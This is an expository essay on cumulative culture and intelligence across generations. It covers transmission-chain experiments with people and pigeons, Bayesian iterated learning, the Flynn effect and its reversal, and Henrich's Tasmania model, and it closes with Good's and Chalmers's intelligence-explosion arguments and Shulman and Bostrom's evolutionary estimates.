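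A large group still needs to recognise its best members. Thompson and colleagues (2022) asked people to put a hidden sequence into order by comparing its items. A few participants discovered efficient procedures, including some that computer scientists use for sorting. These procedures survived when learners could choose whom to learn from. Otherwise, they often died out, and people settled on worse ones that were easier to pass on. Participants inherited a way of solving a problem, which is closer to an increase in intelligence than inheriting a better paper aeroplane. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* concludes that skills can accumulate without accurate understanding as long as people selectively copy successful solutions.

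Selective copying can fail, however, if everyone finds the same wrong idea attractive. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 480 people to feed nine plants in a virtual field with blue, yellow or red nutrients, which cost 2, 6 and 10 units each. The best solution was to use one blue nutrient per plant, which cost 18 units in total. Each chain had four generations of three people. From the second generation on, participants saw the scores and written advice of the three people in the previous generation and chose one to learn from.

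The plants were grey in half of the chains and coloured in the other half, but the colours did not affect the results of any choice. With grey plants, the average score rose by about 17 points per generation. With coloured plants, it rose by about 3, which could easily be chance. The most common approach with coloured plants was to match the nutrients to the flowers, such as using red and blue together for a purple flower. This cost about five times as much as the best solution.

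People with coloured plants were just as keen to learn from success, choosing the highest scorer 78 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for people with grey plants. But they tried fewer different solutions. Only 52 per cent of the solutions in the coloured chains were unique, compared with 78 per cent in the grey ones, so there was less chance of someone finding a better solution for others to copy. Scores also had a random element, which made small improvements harder to notice.

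Accurate copying can become a disadvantage when the world changes. In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (2025), people in chains of six generations learned to catch fish with different baits. The researchers expected every chain to improve, but only those in a stable environment did. Where conditions changed, many participants still told the next generation which bait to use, and the advice was out of date.

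People sometimes pass on a habit without improving anything. *When the City Speaks* (2026) reports that people who read route directions picked up the writers' way of describing a city and used it themselves, even in a different city. The researchers had also expected the descriptions to suit each city better over the generations, but found no systematic change of that kind.

### Pigeons and the dispute over animal culture

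Sasaki and Biro (2017), in *Cumulative culture can emerge from collective intelligence in animal groups*, added the comparison that Caldwell and Millen lacked. They released homing pigeons 8.6 kilometres from home. Each of their ten chains began with one bird, which flew home alone twelve times, enough for most pigeons to settle on a route. It then made twelve flights with a bird new to the site. The researchers then replaced the first bird with another newcomer, and continued this way for five generations. For comparison, ten birds made all sixty flights alone, and ten pairs made them without changing partners.

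By the end of the fifth generation, routes in the chains were 1.2 kilometres shorter than at the end of the first. Over the same period, solo birds shortened their routes by only 0.05 kilometres, and the routes of the fixed pairs grew by 0.04 kilometres. The last pairs in the chains flew about 1 kilometre less than the solo birds and 0.9 kilometres less than the fixed pairs, although no bird in a chain had made more than 24 flights. Some birds got lost or separated, so only eight chains and six fixed pairs remained for the final comparison.

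Sasaki and Biro suggested that pigeons pool what they know, notice which routes are better and keep those. Dalmaijer (2024), in *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, showed that routes might improve through much simpler behaviour. His simulated birds headed roughly for home, stayed near their companion, followed any route they remembered and avoided sharp turns. They couldn't judge routes or communicate. Their routes still got shorter from one generation to the next when newcomers replaced experienced birds, but hardly changed when a bird flew alone or with the same partner.

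An experienced bird in the simulation repeats the detours it remembers. A newcomer has no remembered route, so it tends to stray towards home and pulls its companion with it. The newcomer then remembers this slightly shorter route and follows it with the next partner. When Dalmaijer removed the sense of direction from every generation after the first, the improvement almost vanished. The new information therefore came from each newcomer's sense of direction, much as a human learner can add experience that the teacher never had.

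The simulation also suggests that turnover mainly helps birds that have become stuck. Dalmaijer measured efficiency by dividing the straight-line distance by the distance flown. With the settings that gave the best final routes, chains reached 0.884 and fixed pairs reached 0.875, so changing partners barely improved efficiency. The largest gains per generation occurred when the settings made birds rely heavily on memory.

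Banerjee, Francisco and Kao (2026), in *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons*, combined routes flown by solo birds in seven ways and compared the results with the real flights in the chains. Only simple averaging, in which both birds have equal influence, matched both the length of the routes and how much each bird led. When routes are averaged, one bird's detour to the left partly cancels another's to the right, so neither bird has to know which route is better.

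Averaging is not a very good way to accumulate knowledge, though. The last bird in a chain contributes half of the final route, the one before it a quarter, and so on, so early discoveries soon fade. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a chain of five birds did only about as well as two birds with an equal say. It is then unclear why the fixed pairs ended up flying only about 0.1 kilometres less than birds on their own. Perhaps birds that learn a route together from the start never develop separate routes to average.

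Whether any of this is cumulative culture depends partly on the definition. Sasaki and Biro say it is, but acknowledge that the routes became more efficient without becoming more complex, and that no route can be shorter than a straight line home. Dalmaijer used the term in an early version of his paper, *Cumulative culture spontaneously emerges in social navigators with imprecise memory* (2022), but dropped it from the published version. Banerjee and colleagues doubt that the pigeons qualify, because the birds show no sign of recognising a better route and keeping it.

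Researchers have made similar claims about the songs of finches and whales and the tools of crows and chimpanzees. Sceptics reply that an animal that seems to copy an invention may have worked it out for itself. Experiments could help settle this, but *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* (Caldwell, Atkinson and colleagues, 2019) found few that had tested other species. For the question of whether intelligence can increase across generations, how skills improve matters more than what the process is called. Averaging helps when everyone is roughly right and their errors differ, but it is unlikely to produce a complicated invention that nobody has come close to making.

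### Chains that return to what learners expect

In another kind of chain, which psychologists call iterated learning, learners only have to reproduce what they were taught and aren't rewarded for improving it. Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) taught people made-up words for pictures of moving coloured shapes. The first person in each chain learned random words, and each person's answers in a test became the next person's lesson. Participants didn't know they were learning from someone else's answers.

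The languages became much easier to learn, but mainly because people used the same word for more and more pictures. Such a language is not much use for telling someone which picture you mean. In a second experiment, the researchers removed duplicate words before each lesson. The languages then developed a structure in which different parts of a word stood for different features, such as colour and movement. This structure appeared without anyone intending it, because learners preferred regular patterns and the researchers had blocked the easiest way to simplify the languages.

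*Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning* (2025) reports a similar change in sequences, with copying errors falling from 43 to 28 per cent over nine generations. But the sequences also shrank from 12 items to 9.4 on average, so later participants had an easier task. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* shows that structure can emerge in chains of other primates too, which suggests that it doesn't require human language.

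Griffiths and Kalish (2007) modeled a chain of learners in which each learns from the one before. Each learner starts with a prior, which is the probability they give to each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. They update these probabilities by Bayes's rule using evidence from their teacher, adopt one hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities, and then produce evidence for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if everyone has the same prior and the evidence always leaves some doubt, the chance that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches its prior probability as the chain grows, regardless of what the first person taught.

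Suppose there are two hypotheses, A and B, and everyone starts out giving A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. Each teacher provides one cue, which points to the hypothesis they hold 90 per cent of the time. After a cue for A, the learner's probability for A is

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.72 / 0.74 ≈ 0.973

After a cue for B it is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.308. A teacher who holds B gives the B cue 90 per cent of the time, so the chance that the learner adopts A is

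0.9 × 0.308 + 0.1 × 0.973 ≈ 0.37

The same calculation for a teacher who holds A gives about 0.91. The second learner's teacher may hold either hypothesis, so that learner's chance of holding A is 0.37 × 0.91 + 0.63 × 0.37, or about 0.57. The chance then keeps moving towards 0.8:

| Learners since the first teacher | Chance of A if the first teacher held B | Chance of A if the first teacher held A |
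|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

An example with 100 teachers, of whom 80 hold A and 20 hold B, shows why the share holding A stops changing at 80%. On average, the teachers give 74 cues for A and 26 for B. About 72 of the learners who see an A cue adopt A, and so do about 8 of those who see a B cue, so about 80 learners hold A, the same number as among the teachers.

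The theorem depends on learners choosing each hypothesis at random, with the probability they assign to it. If they always chose the likelier hypothesis, each learner in this example would follow the cue, and the chain would tend towards equal numbers of A and B. People may do something in between, so real chains may not match the prior exactly.

The calculation does not take into account which hypothesis is better. If A and B are two ways of making a tool and B works better, four out of five learners will still end up using A. More careful teaching only delays this. If the teacher gave three cues instead of one, the first learner would adopt A only about 11 per cent of the time, but that rate would still rise gradually to 80 per cent along the chain of learners.

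Selective copying changes the outcome, and combining good teaching with a good test works much better than either does alone. Suppose each learner in a large population looks at two people from the previous generation, can see that B works better, and learns from a B user if either of them uses B. The share using A then falls from 80 per cent to about 52 per cent and stays there. With ten people to choose from, it still settles at about 37 per cent, because one cue from a B user often fails to convince the learner. If the learner also gets three cues instead of one, it settles at about 11 per cent.

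Saral and colleagues' experiment with coloured plants can be understood in the same way. Participants had scores and could choose whom to copy, but matching colours was such a natural idea that they kept returning to it. Learners can overcome what they already expect only if the external test is strong enough and they try enough alternatives.

### Better methods with the same native ability

The wheel settings shown on the screen in Lille improved from person to person, but the fifth person in a chain was no cleverer by birth than the first. A fifth participant who never saw those settings would have had to start where the first one did. The pigeons' routes likewise improved without any change in their brains. Both the human and pigeon chains produced better results than their first members had managed, and the pigeon chains also outdid birds that had practised alone for much longer.

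Whether intelligence increased depends on what people inherit. A good wheel setting solves one problem, whereas a sorting procedure works on any items a person can compare. Learning the procedure therefore lets someone solve more problems, though still only of one kind. If people inherited enough such procedures, they could become more intelligent in the sense used here, even if they were born with the same ability as their ancestors.

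The experiments support repeated improvement over a few generations, each lasting minutes or days. They provide much less evidence about whether the gains can continue, because the wheel had a top speed, the pigeons couldn't fly a shorter route than a straight line, and no plan for feeding the plants could beat nine blue nutrients.

*Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* illustrates this limit with the spears that chimpanzees make by biting the ends of branches. Chimpanzees who copied each other perfectly might find better and better ways to bite, but biting crushes and dampens the wood, which limits how sharp the spears can get. To make sharper spears, they would have to discover another method, such as scraping the wood with a stone. Participants in Lille were similarly limited, because they could make the wheel faster only by moving its weights.

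## Test scores and technology across human generations

Outside the laboratory, people have passed on skills for thousands of years without being confined to a task with a built-in limit, such as a wheel with a top speed. A ten-year-old can now do multiplications on paper that most adults in a society without written numbers could not do. It is hard to tell from history whether the child is more intelligent or only better equipped. Test scores come closest to measuring individual ability, because people take the tests without help or instruments, but the scores go back only about a century. Tools go back much further, but the tools a society can make are weak evidence of what any one of its members can do.

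### A century of rising scores

In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn showed that average scores on intelligence tests had been rising in many countries. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect. It is easy to miss because publishers regularly reset the average score to 100, but it appears when the same people score higher on an old version of a test than on a new one, or when later generations score higher than earlier ones on the same test.

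Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined results from almost 4 million people in 31 countries, tested between 1909 and 2013. The gains differed by type of ability:

| Ability | Typical task | Gain per decade, in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | Continuing a series of numbers | 4.1 |
| Spatial | Recognising a cube after it has been turned | 3.0 |
| Full scale | A mixture of tasks | 2.8 |
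| Crystallized | Explaining words or recalling facts | 2.1 |

The gain in full-scale IQ is about 7 points per 25-year generation. Genes can't explain a change that fast, since the rough estimate from ancient DNA was 2.5 points over about 400 generations.

At the usual round figure of 3 points a decade, scores rise by 18 points over 60 years. A person with an average score in 1930 would therefore score only 82 on the norms of 1990, below about 88 per cent of the later population. Roughly one person in five in 1930 would score under 70, a common threshold for diagnosing intellectual disability, compared with about 2 per cent on the norms of their own time. Letters and newspapers from 1930 make this hard to believe. Flynn found the reverse calculation just as implausible. By the old norms, the Netherlands of the 1980s was full of potential geniuses, but he saw no sign of the cultural renaissance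 they should have produced.

He first suspected that the gains were too large to be real and might come from unrepresentative samples or practice with tests. By 1994, as Pietschnig and Voracek recount, he thought people had become better at some kinds of abstract problem-solving but not more intelligent as such.

The figure of 82 is less strange when fluid and crystallized abilities are considered separately. At the rates in the table, the average person of 1930 would score about 75 on fluid tests by the norms of 1990, but 87 on crystallized tests. Someone who scores 82 today is usually weak at most things, whereas the person from 1930 would be only moderately behind in vocabulary but far behind in abstract puzzles. Despite the same total, the two would probably cope very differently with everyday life.

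### Why scores rose

Flynn later attributed the rise in scores to people learning to apply abstract categories to ordinary things. One test question is what dogs and rabbits have in common. He thought a person in 1900 would probably have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while the answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals. The hunting answer is more useful on a farm. But someone in the habit of sorting things into categories and reasoning about unfamiliar cases can solve many problems in science, law and programming that someone without this habit can't. If the habit spread, it was a real gain in ability.

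Better health probably contributed too. Malnourished children do worse on fluid tests than on crystallized ones, so better food would raise fluid scores more, roughly as observed. Fighting infections also takes energy from a growing brain. According to research that Pietschnig and Voracek cite, removing lead from paint and petrol may account for 4 to 5 points in the United States since the 1970s. However, if nutrition were the only cause, the gains should be about the same at every age from infancy, but adults gained more than children.

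School is the cause that researchers have measured best. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 sets of data on more than 600,000 people. Clever children tend to stay at school longer, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect. They therefore used only three kinds of study that try to avoid this problem:

- Studies that tested people before and after their schooling diverged, and allowed for the earlier score, found a gain of about 1.2 IQ points per extra year of school.
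- Studies of laws that raised the school-leaving age found about 2.1 points. In Norway, for example, the law took effect in different municipalities at different times, which let researchers compare otherwise similar young men.
- Studies of children born just before or after the cut-off date for starting school found about 5.2 points.

The third figure is the least useful here because many of the studies behind it used tests of reading, arithmetic and science, which schools teach directly, and none followed the children into adulthood. The first two designs tested people at average ages of 63 and 48, so those gains lasted.

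If average schooling rises by six years over six decades, and each extra year of schooling adds 1.2 to 2.1 points, schooling would account for 7 to 13 of the 18 points. This assumes that the sixth extra year helps as much as the first. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study that had tested this assumption, and they expected the benefit to shrink as years were added.

Pietschnig and Voracek doubt that schooling can explain the large gains on fluid tests, which need little knowledge. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's results weaken this objection. When laws kept children in school longer, fluid scores rose by about 2.3 points for each extra year, at least as much as crystallized scores. Scores also rose among children too young for school, which is harder to attribute to schooling.

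Small improvements may also have reinforced each other. Dickens and Flynn (2001) proposed that people who become slightly better at reasoning choose more demanding work and company, which improves their reasoning further, and that their surroundings also become more demanding as other people improve. If each point of improvement leads to another half point, an initial gain of 1 point grows to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2 points. Growth then stops unless something new starts it again. It would sustain itself only if each point led to at least one more.

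### Do the tests still measure the same thing?

Anyone who compares generations by their scores assumes that a given score means the same in both. Psychologists write a person's score on one part of a test as

score = ν + λ × ability + error

where ν is the score to expect from someone whose ability is zero on the chosen scale, and λ is how much the score rises with ability. The test measures the same thing in two generations only if ν and λ are the same in both. If children get used to multiple-choice puzzles and learn to guess instead of leaving blanks, ν may go up by two marks. The later generation then scores two marks higher at every level of ability.

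Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, checked this assumption for five tests. They used original Dutch data, including scores of adults from 1967 and 1999, and reanalysed results from two earlier articles. The assumption failed because some parts of the tests had become easier or harder for people of the same underlying ability.

So we can't treat an 18-point gain in scores as an 18-point gain in ability. Ability may still have changed, because the bias can go in either direction. Practice with puzzles makes later generations look more able than they are, while a vocabulary test full of outdated words makes them look less able. Pietschnig and Voracek also point out that scores were already rising before timed multiple-choice tests became common, so guessing can't be the main cause.

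People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use this tendency to calculate a statistical factor called general ability, or *g*. If *g* had risen, scores should have risen most on the parts of a test most closely related to it. Critics call the gains "hollow" because scores often didn't follow this pattern.

Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, examined 1,187 twins from around Louisville, Kentucky, who took a standard children's test at various ages between 1957 and 1999. Scores rose by about 3 points a decade. On eight of the test's eleven parts, the change was larger or smaller than predicted by that part's relation to *g*, the general factor. Scores on picture and block puzzles rose more than expected, and vocabulary scores rose less. The single-factor model fitted the data poorly, so the exact deviations are uncertain, but most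 earlier studies also found that gains were not proportional to *g*.

Giangrande and colleagues still reject the word "hollow". They argue that iodine deficiency and brain injuries also affect some abilities more than others, yet nobody dismisses the damage for that reason. Their argument is right, at least for intelligence in the sense used here, because a person who gets better at several kinds of reasoning can solve more problems, whether or not the improvements match a statistical factor. But the range of improvement matters, since a gain confined to one type of puzzle would matter little.

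The gains also seem to have been uneven across people. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (2026) reports that gains among Danish conscripts from the 1950s to the 1980s were larger for lower scorers. Pietschnig and Voracek list several other countries where scores became less spread out, though this did not happen in every country. Better food and longer schooling for the poor would have this effect. The average would then rise mainly because fewer people fell far short of what they could do, and there is a limit to that kind of improvement.

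### The slowdown and the reversal

The rise in intelligence test scores seems to be ending in many countries. Worldwide gains on fluid tests fell from 0.43 points a year between 1952 and 1985 to 0.22 between 1985 and 2013. On crystallized tests, they fell from 0.30 points a year to 0.04 after 1987. In some places, scores have fallen. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* (2021), a study of Danish men, cites a review that found declines in seven European countries and another analysis that found them in thirteen countries on several continents.

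Some researchers blamed the declines on immigration, or on more children being born to parents with low scores. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) tested these explanations by comparing brothers in the records of Norwegian conscripts born between 1962 and 1991. Average scores rose for men born up to about 1975 and then fell. If scores were falling only because a different mix of families was having children, younger brothers would do as well as older ones, apart from the small advantage first-born sons usually have. Instead, the rise, the turning point and the fall all appeared within families, so something in the surroundings of Norwegian boys must have changed.

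American evidence points to a larger role for differences between families. *Family-level intelligence and maternal health* (2025) describes studies in which most of the increase appeared between families that started having children earlier and those that started later, rather than between siblings. The cause isn't necessarily genetic, since parents who had their first child in 1990 may have read and talked to all their children differently from parents who started in 1970.

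It is less clear what the Norwegian men lost. Their scores fell most in arithmetic and vocabulary. The review of Nordic military testing mentions two ordinary explanations: people now do sums on digital devices, and the vocabulary tests are out of date. It also describes a recent study of the Norwegian armed forces that attributes changes in scores to shifts in what the tests measure and to people specialising in different skills.

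These explanations don't cover every case. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports a decline in fluid reasoning after checking that the test measured the same thing throughout. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025) suggests that the benefits of nutrition, medical care and other influences may have reached a ceiling. A ceiling would explain why scores stop rising but not why they fall.

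For three or four generations, people scored higher on tests than their parents on average, and no change in their genes could account for it. These repeated gains in test scores are well established. Ability probably rose repeatedly too, though by less, and the gains were not sustained. A conscript who is worse at arithmetic than his father but always carries a calculator can solve more arithmetic problems than his father could, and tests of unaided skill don't measure that improvement.

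### The ratchet

The calculator belongs to the second kind of inheritance. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares cumulative culture to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that can turn forwards but not slip back. Somebody improves a tool, others learn to make the improved version accurately, and the next inventor starts from there. Tomasello thought many animals invent things but don't copy inventions accurately. In his view, chimpanzees who watch a skilled individual mostly learn what result is possible, while children also learn how the person did it and why.

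The human and chimpanzee lines separated only about six million years ago. Michael Tomasello's *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition* (1999) argues that this was too little time for natural selection to produce language, mathematics and complex technology as separate adaptations. In his view, one change could have been enough if it made people much better at learning from each other, because they would then have developed these skills over many generations.

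Populations can also lose technology over generations. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia at least 10,000 years ago. Tasmanians once made bone tools, but these became rarer in the archaeological record and then disappeared. When Europeans arrived, they recorded only about two dozen kinds of tool among the island's few thousand inhabitants, far fewer than on the mainland. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) proposed that the population was too small to keep its most difficult skills.

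His model works as follows:

1. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one.
2. Copying is imperfect. The most common result falls short of the model by an amount α, which is larger for difficult skills.
3. Results vary from learner to learner by an amount that depends on β. A few people, through luck or insight, do better than the person they copied.
4. The best of the new generation becomes the model for the next.

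With N learners and the particular bell-like curve that Henrich chose for the results, the average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. The first term is the loss through poor copying. The second is the gain from rare improvements, which grows with the number of learners because more attempts make an exceptional one likelier. Setting β at 1 gives these changes per generation:

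| Learners | Easier skill (α = 7) | Harder skill (α = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −1.1 | −3.1 |
| 4,000 | +1.9 | −0.1 |
| 100,000 | +5.1 | +3.1 |

A population of 4,000 improves the easier skill and slowly loses the harder one, although its members are exactly as able as those of the larger population. If 200 of them are isolated, that smaller group loses both skills.

The formula also predicts that a population of constant size will improve by the same amount each generation indefinitely, but only because it holds α fixed. More advanced skills are usually harder to copy, and if α rises as the skill improves, progress stops when the two terms balance. With β at 1, that happens at an α of about 8.9 for 4,000 learners and 13.5 for 400,000, so a hundred times as many people can maintain skills only about one and a half times as hard to copy. Sustained improvement would need a population that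 keeps multiplying, or better ways of teaching and recording skills.

### Islands and objections

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) tested the idea on fishing tools from ten island societies in Oceania. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool, and more complex ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii therefore had about 250 times as many people but only about five and a half times as many kinds of tool, or roughly a quarter more kinds for each doubling of the population. The sample is small, however, and has large exceptions. The Trobriand Islands had about 8,000 people and 19 kinds of tool, while Tikopia had 1,500 people and 22.

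The anthropologist Dwight Read objected to both the model and the example. He argued that people's needs affect their tools more than the size of their population does. People make specialised and elaborate equipment where food is scarce for part of the year and a failed hunt can mean starvation, but such equipment is a waste of work where they can rely on simpler methods. On this view, the Tasmanians had adequate technology for their island and had not lost anything they badly needed.

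Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) further objected that in many small societies, children learn mostly from their parents and other close relatives, not from the best craftsman among thousands. If so, extra people add much less than the model predicts. They also noted that studies of hunter-gatherers mostly find no relation between population size and the number of tools, whereas Kline and Boyd, who did find one, studied islanders who grew food. Estimates of prehistoric populations are too uncertain to decide the matter. Henrich and other supporters replied that the theory is about how many people can learn from each other, which a census of one group doesn't measure. This is a fair reply, but it makes the theory harder to test, because archaeologists can rarely tell who learned from whom.

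The laboratory experiments with arrowheads and fishing nets make it likely that group size can affect technology, but they don't show that it explains what happened in Tasmania. Technology can also affect population size on an island, since better fishing tools feed more people.

### What people inherit

Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, his model doesn't specify whether the ability belongs to individuals or to the group. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) attribute much of it to the group, which they call a collective brain. New ideas come from lucky accidents, small improvements and combinations of existing ideas, and all three become more common when many people with different knowledge are in contact. Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently, a coincidence that is easier to explain if most of the ideas behind the theory were already in circulation.

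Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* uses the deaths of two explorers to show how much individuals depend on their group's knowledge. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of supplies in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. The explorers copied them in eating nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour, but didn't follow all the steps for preparing it. Without those steps, nardoo is mildly poisonous and deprives the body of a vitamin. Both men died. The Yandruwandha had inherited a method that even an intelligent adult couldn't work out in the time available, and they could use it without knowing the chemistry.

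If intelligence is the ability to solve a wide range of problems, groups of people have become far more intelligent over the past ten thousand years, though their individual members may have changed much less. Muthukrishna and Henrich think group and individual intelligence are linked. They suggest that a larger collective brain also gives each person more ideas to think with, and they count the rise in IQ scores as one of its effects.

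The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), arguing that people learn many of their ways of thinking from each other. Most theories of culture hold that people learn what to think about from others but inherit their ways of thinking genetically. Heyes calls the learned ways of thinking cognitive gadgets, and her clearest example is reading. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people couldn't read, so there has been no time to evolve genes for it. Yet learning to read changes how the brain responds to print and speech, and a fluent reader can't look at a familiar word without reading it.

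She applies the same reasoning to imitation, understanding other people's thoughts, and language. She thinks genes contribute mainly by making babies more sociable and attentive and by strengthening general learning and memory. Many psychologists think she understates the role of genes, especially in language, which children everywhere learn early and without lessons.

A new sign language in Nicaragua provides some evidence for her view. Deaf children created it after schools brought them together from the late 1970s, and later pupils learned it from them and enriched it. Pyers and Senghas (2009) tested whether small groups of adults could predict what someone with a mistaken belief would do. The first signers often failed, while younger ones who had learned a version with more words for thinking and knowing did much better. Two years later, some of the older signers had learned such words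 and improved as well. The younger signers had surpassed the people they learned the language from in a way of reasoning, not just in knowledge.

If Heyes is right, culture can make individuals more intelligent, and a better way of thinking can help people find still better ones. On the collective-brain view, a group may keep advancing while its members' intelligence stays much the same. It is hard to tell from historical records which view is right. In the century when test scores rose, people also stayed at school longer, ate better, caught fewer diseases, had smaller families, moved to cities and acquired new machines. Scores rose more in countries that grew richer, but Pietschnig and Voracek accept that education may have produced the wealth, rather than the wealth raising the scores.

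Even the effect of literacy is hard to isolate, because most people learn to read at school, along with much else. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole (1981) found an exception among the Vai of Liberia, who have their own script and teach it at home. Vai people who could read this script but had never been to school did better than people who couldn't read on some tasks close to reading and writing, such as explaining a game clearly to someone who couldn't see it, but no better on most tests of abstract reasoning. Those who had been to school did better mainly at explaining their answers.

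## From evolution and culture to created successors: the argument and its critics

Evolution changed hominid brains without any mind directing it. Culture depends on minds, but people who inherited better tools and methods were born with much the same brains as their ancestors. Neither process has involved a mind deliberately making a more intelligent one, so anyone who predicts a long line of created successors needs an argument as well as these two precedents. Most modern versions of that argument go back to a passage I. J. Good published in 1965.

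### Good's argument

Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

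In a 2010 article, Chalmers fills in a missing step in the argument. Let f(x) be the intelligence of the best mind that a maker of intelligence x can produce, and suppose that f(x) always rises with x. If people, at level h, make a machine at a higher level m, then f(h) is at least m, because people made the machine. Since m is higher than h, f(m) is greater than f(h), and therefore greater than m. The machine can thus make something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to whatever it makes.

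If greater intelligence always makes a better designer, then once a mind has designed a successor more intelligent than itself, the process can be repeated. This doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, because each gain may be smaller than the last. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow depends on an assumption about the size of the gains that he didn't justify.

He also compares the machine with individual people, but teams design machines, and a machine that outdoes each member of a team may not outdo the whole team. People could probably solve this by running many copies of the machine, but then a group of machines would make the next generation, rather than a single machine.

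Chalmers distinguishes Good's intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years. Physical limits would end this long before the speed became infinite, but the example shows that progress can accelerate in calendar time even if no generation improves on its maker by more than the last one did.

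### The argument from evolution

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues for each stage separately. One of his arguments for the first stage relies on evolution:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
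2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce AI before long. (He takes "before long" to mean within centuries.)
3. So there will be AI before long, unless something prevents people from using this ability.

He supports the second premise by pointing out that evolution had no intelligence or foresight. People have both, so they should be able to get the same result much faster. He suggests adding that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously", to exclude divine help and extraordinary luck.

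Evolution proves that intelligence can come from something that has none. But the argument's conclusion is only that people can make a machine about as intelligent as an average person, which wouldn't exceed its makers. The argument also compares people with evolution, a very different kind of maker that isn't a mind and had an enormous number of trials. One very rough estimate is that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth.

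Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that people could either rerun something like evolution on computers, or take evolution's success at producing intelligence as a sign that the problem isn't very hard and look for their own solution.

Rerunning evolution looks hopeless without large shortcuts. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10²⁵ neurons exist at any one time, in animals of every kind from insects to mammals. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to simulate them a billion times faster than they really work. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations per simulated second, so the total is

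10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ operations per second

The fastest supercomputer at the time reached about 10¹⁶. If computers became ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, as ordinary ones had been doing, closing the gap would take about 140 years. It would take longer with more detailed models of neurons.

However, much of what evolution did had nothing to do with intelligence. It also produced immune systems and cell chemistry, and it kept repeating mutations that had always been lethal. Engineers could skip all this and test candidates on problems that require thinking. Shulman and Bostrom say no one knows whether this would reduce the work by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, but they doubt the savings would be large enough.

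The remaining possibility is that engineers will find a method of their own. As Shulman and Bostrom note, confidence in the engineers must rest on something other than evolution. Someone confident enough that clever people can solve even extremely hard problems wouldn't need the evolutionary argument.

### Could human intelligence be a fluke?

Both ways of using evolution's success assume that human intelligence wasn't extraordinarily hard to evolve. We can't infer this from the fact that it evolved on Earth, the only planet we have been able to examine closely. Even if intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, every civilization that asks the question will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, because nobody is around to ask on the others. Philosophers call this an observation-selection effect.

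Abilities that observers don't need are more informative. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets like ours. We could have existed without echolocation, so finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

Shulman and Bostrom apply this reasoning to animals outside the human line. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants each evolved good memories and tool use separately. This makes it unlikely that the path from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals required extraordinary luck. It doesn't rule out luck in the origin of nervous systems, which all these animals inherited, or in the step from a crow's intelligence to a human's, since no other living species has reached the human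 level.

The timing of evolution provides some evidence about this last stretch. The economist Robin Hanson compares evolution to someone who has one hour to pick several locks by trial and error. If we look only at the people who succeed, every hard lock will seem to have taken about the same time, whether it would normally take ten hours or a million years. The time left at the end will also be about as long as a hard lock took.

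Earth will probably remain habitable for about another billion years, out of a total of about 5.5 billion, so there can't have been very many hard steps. In Hanson's model with seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. The model also makes it very likely that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split.

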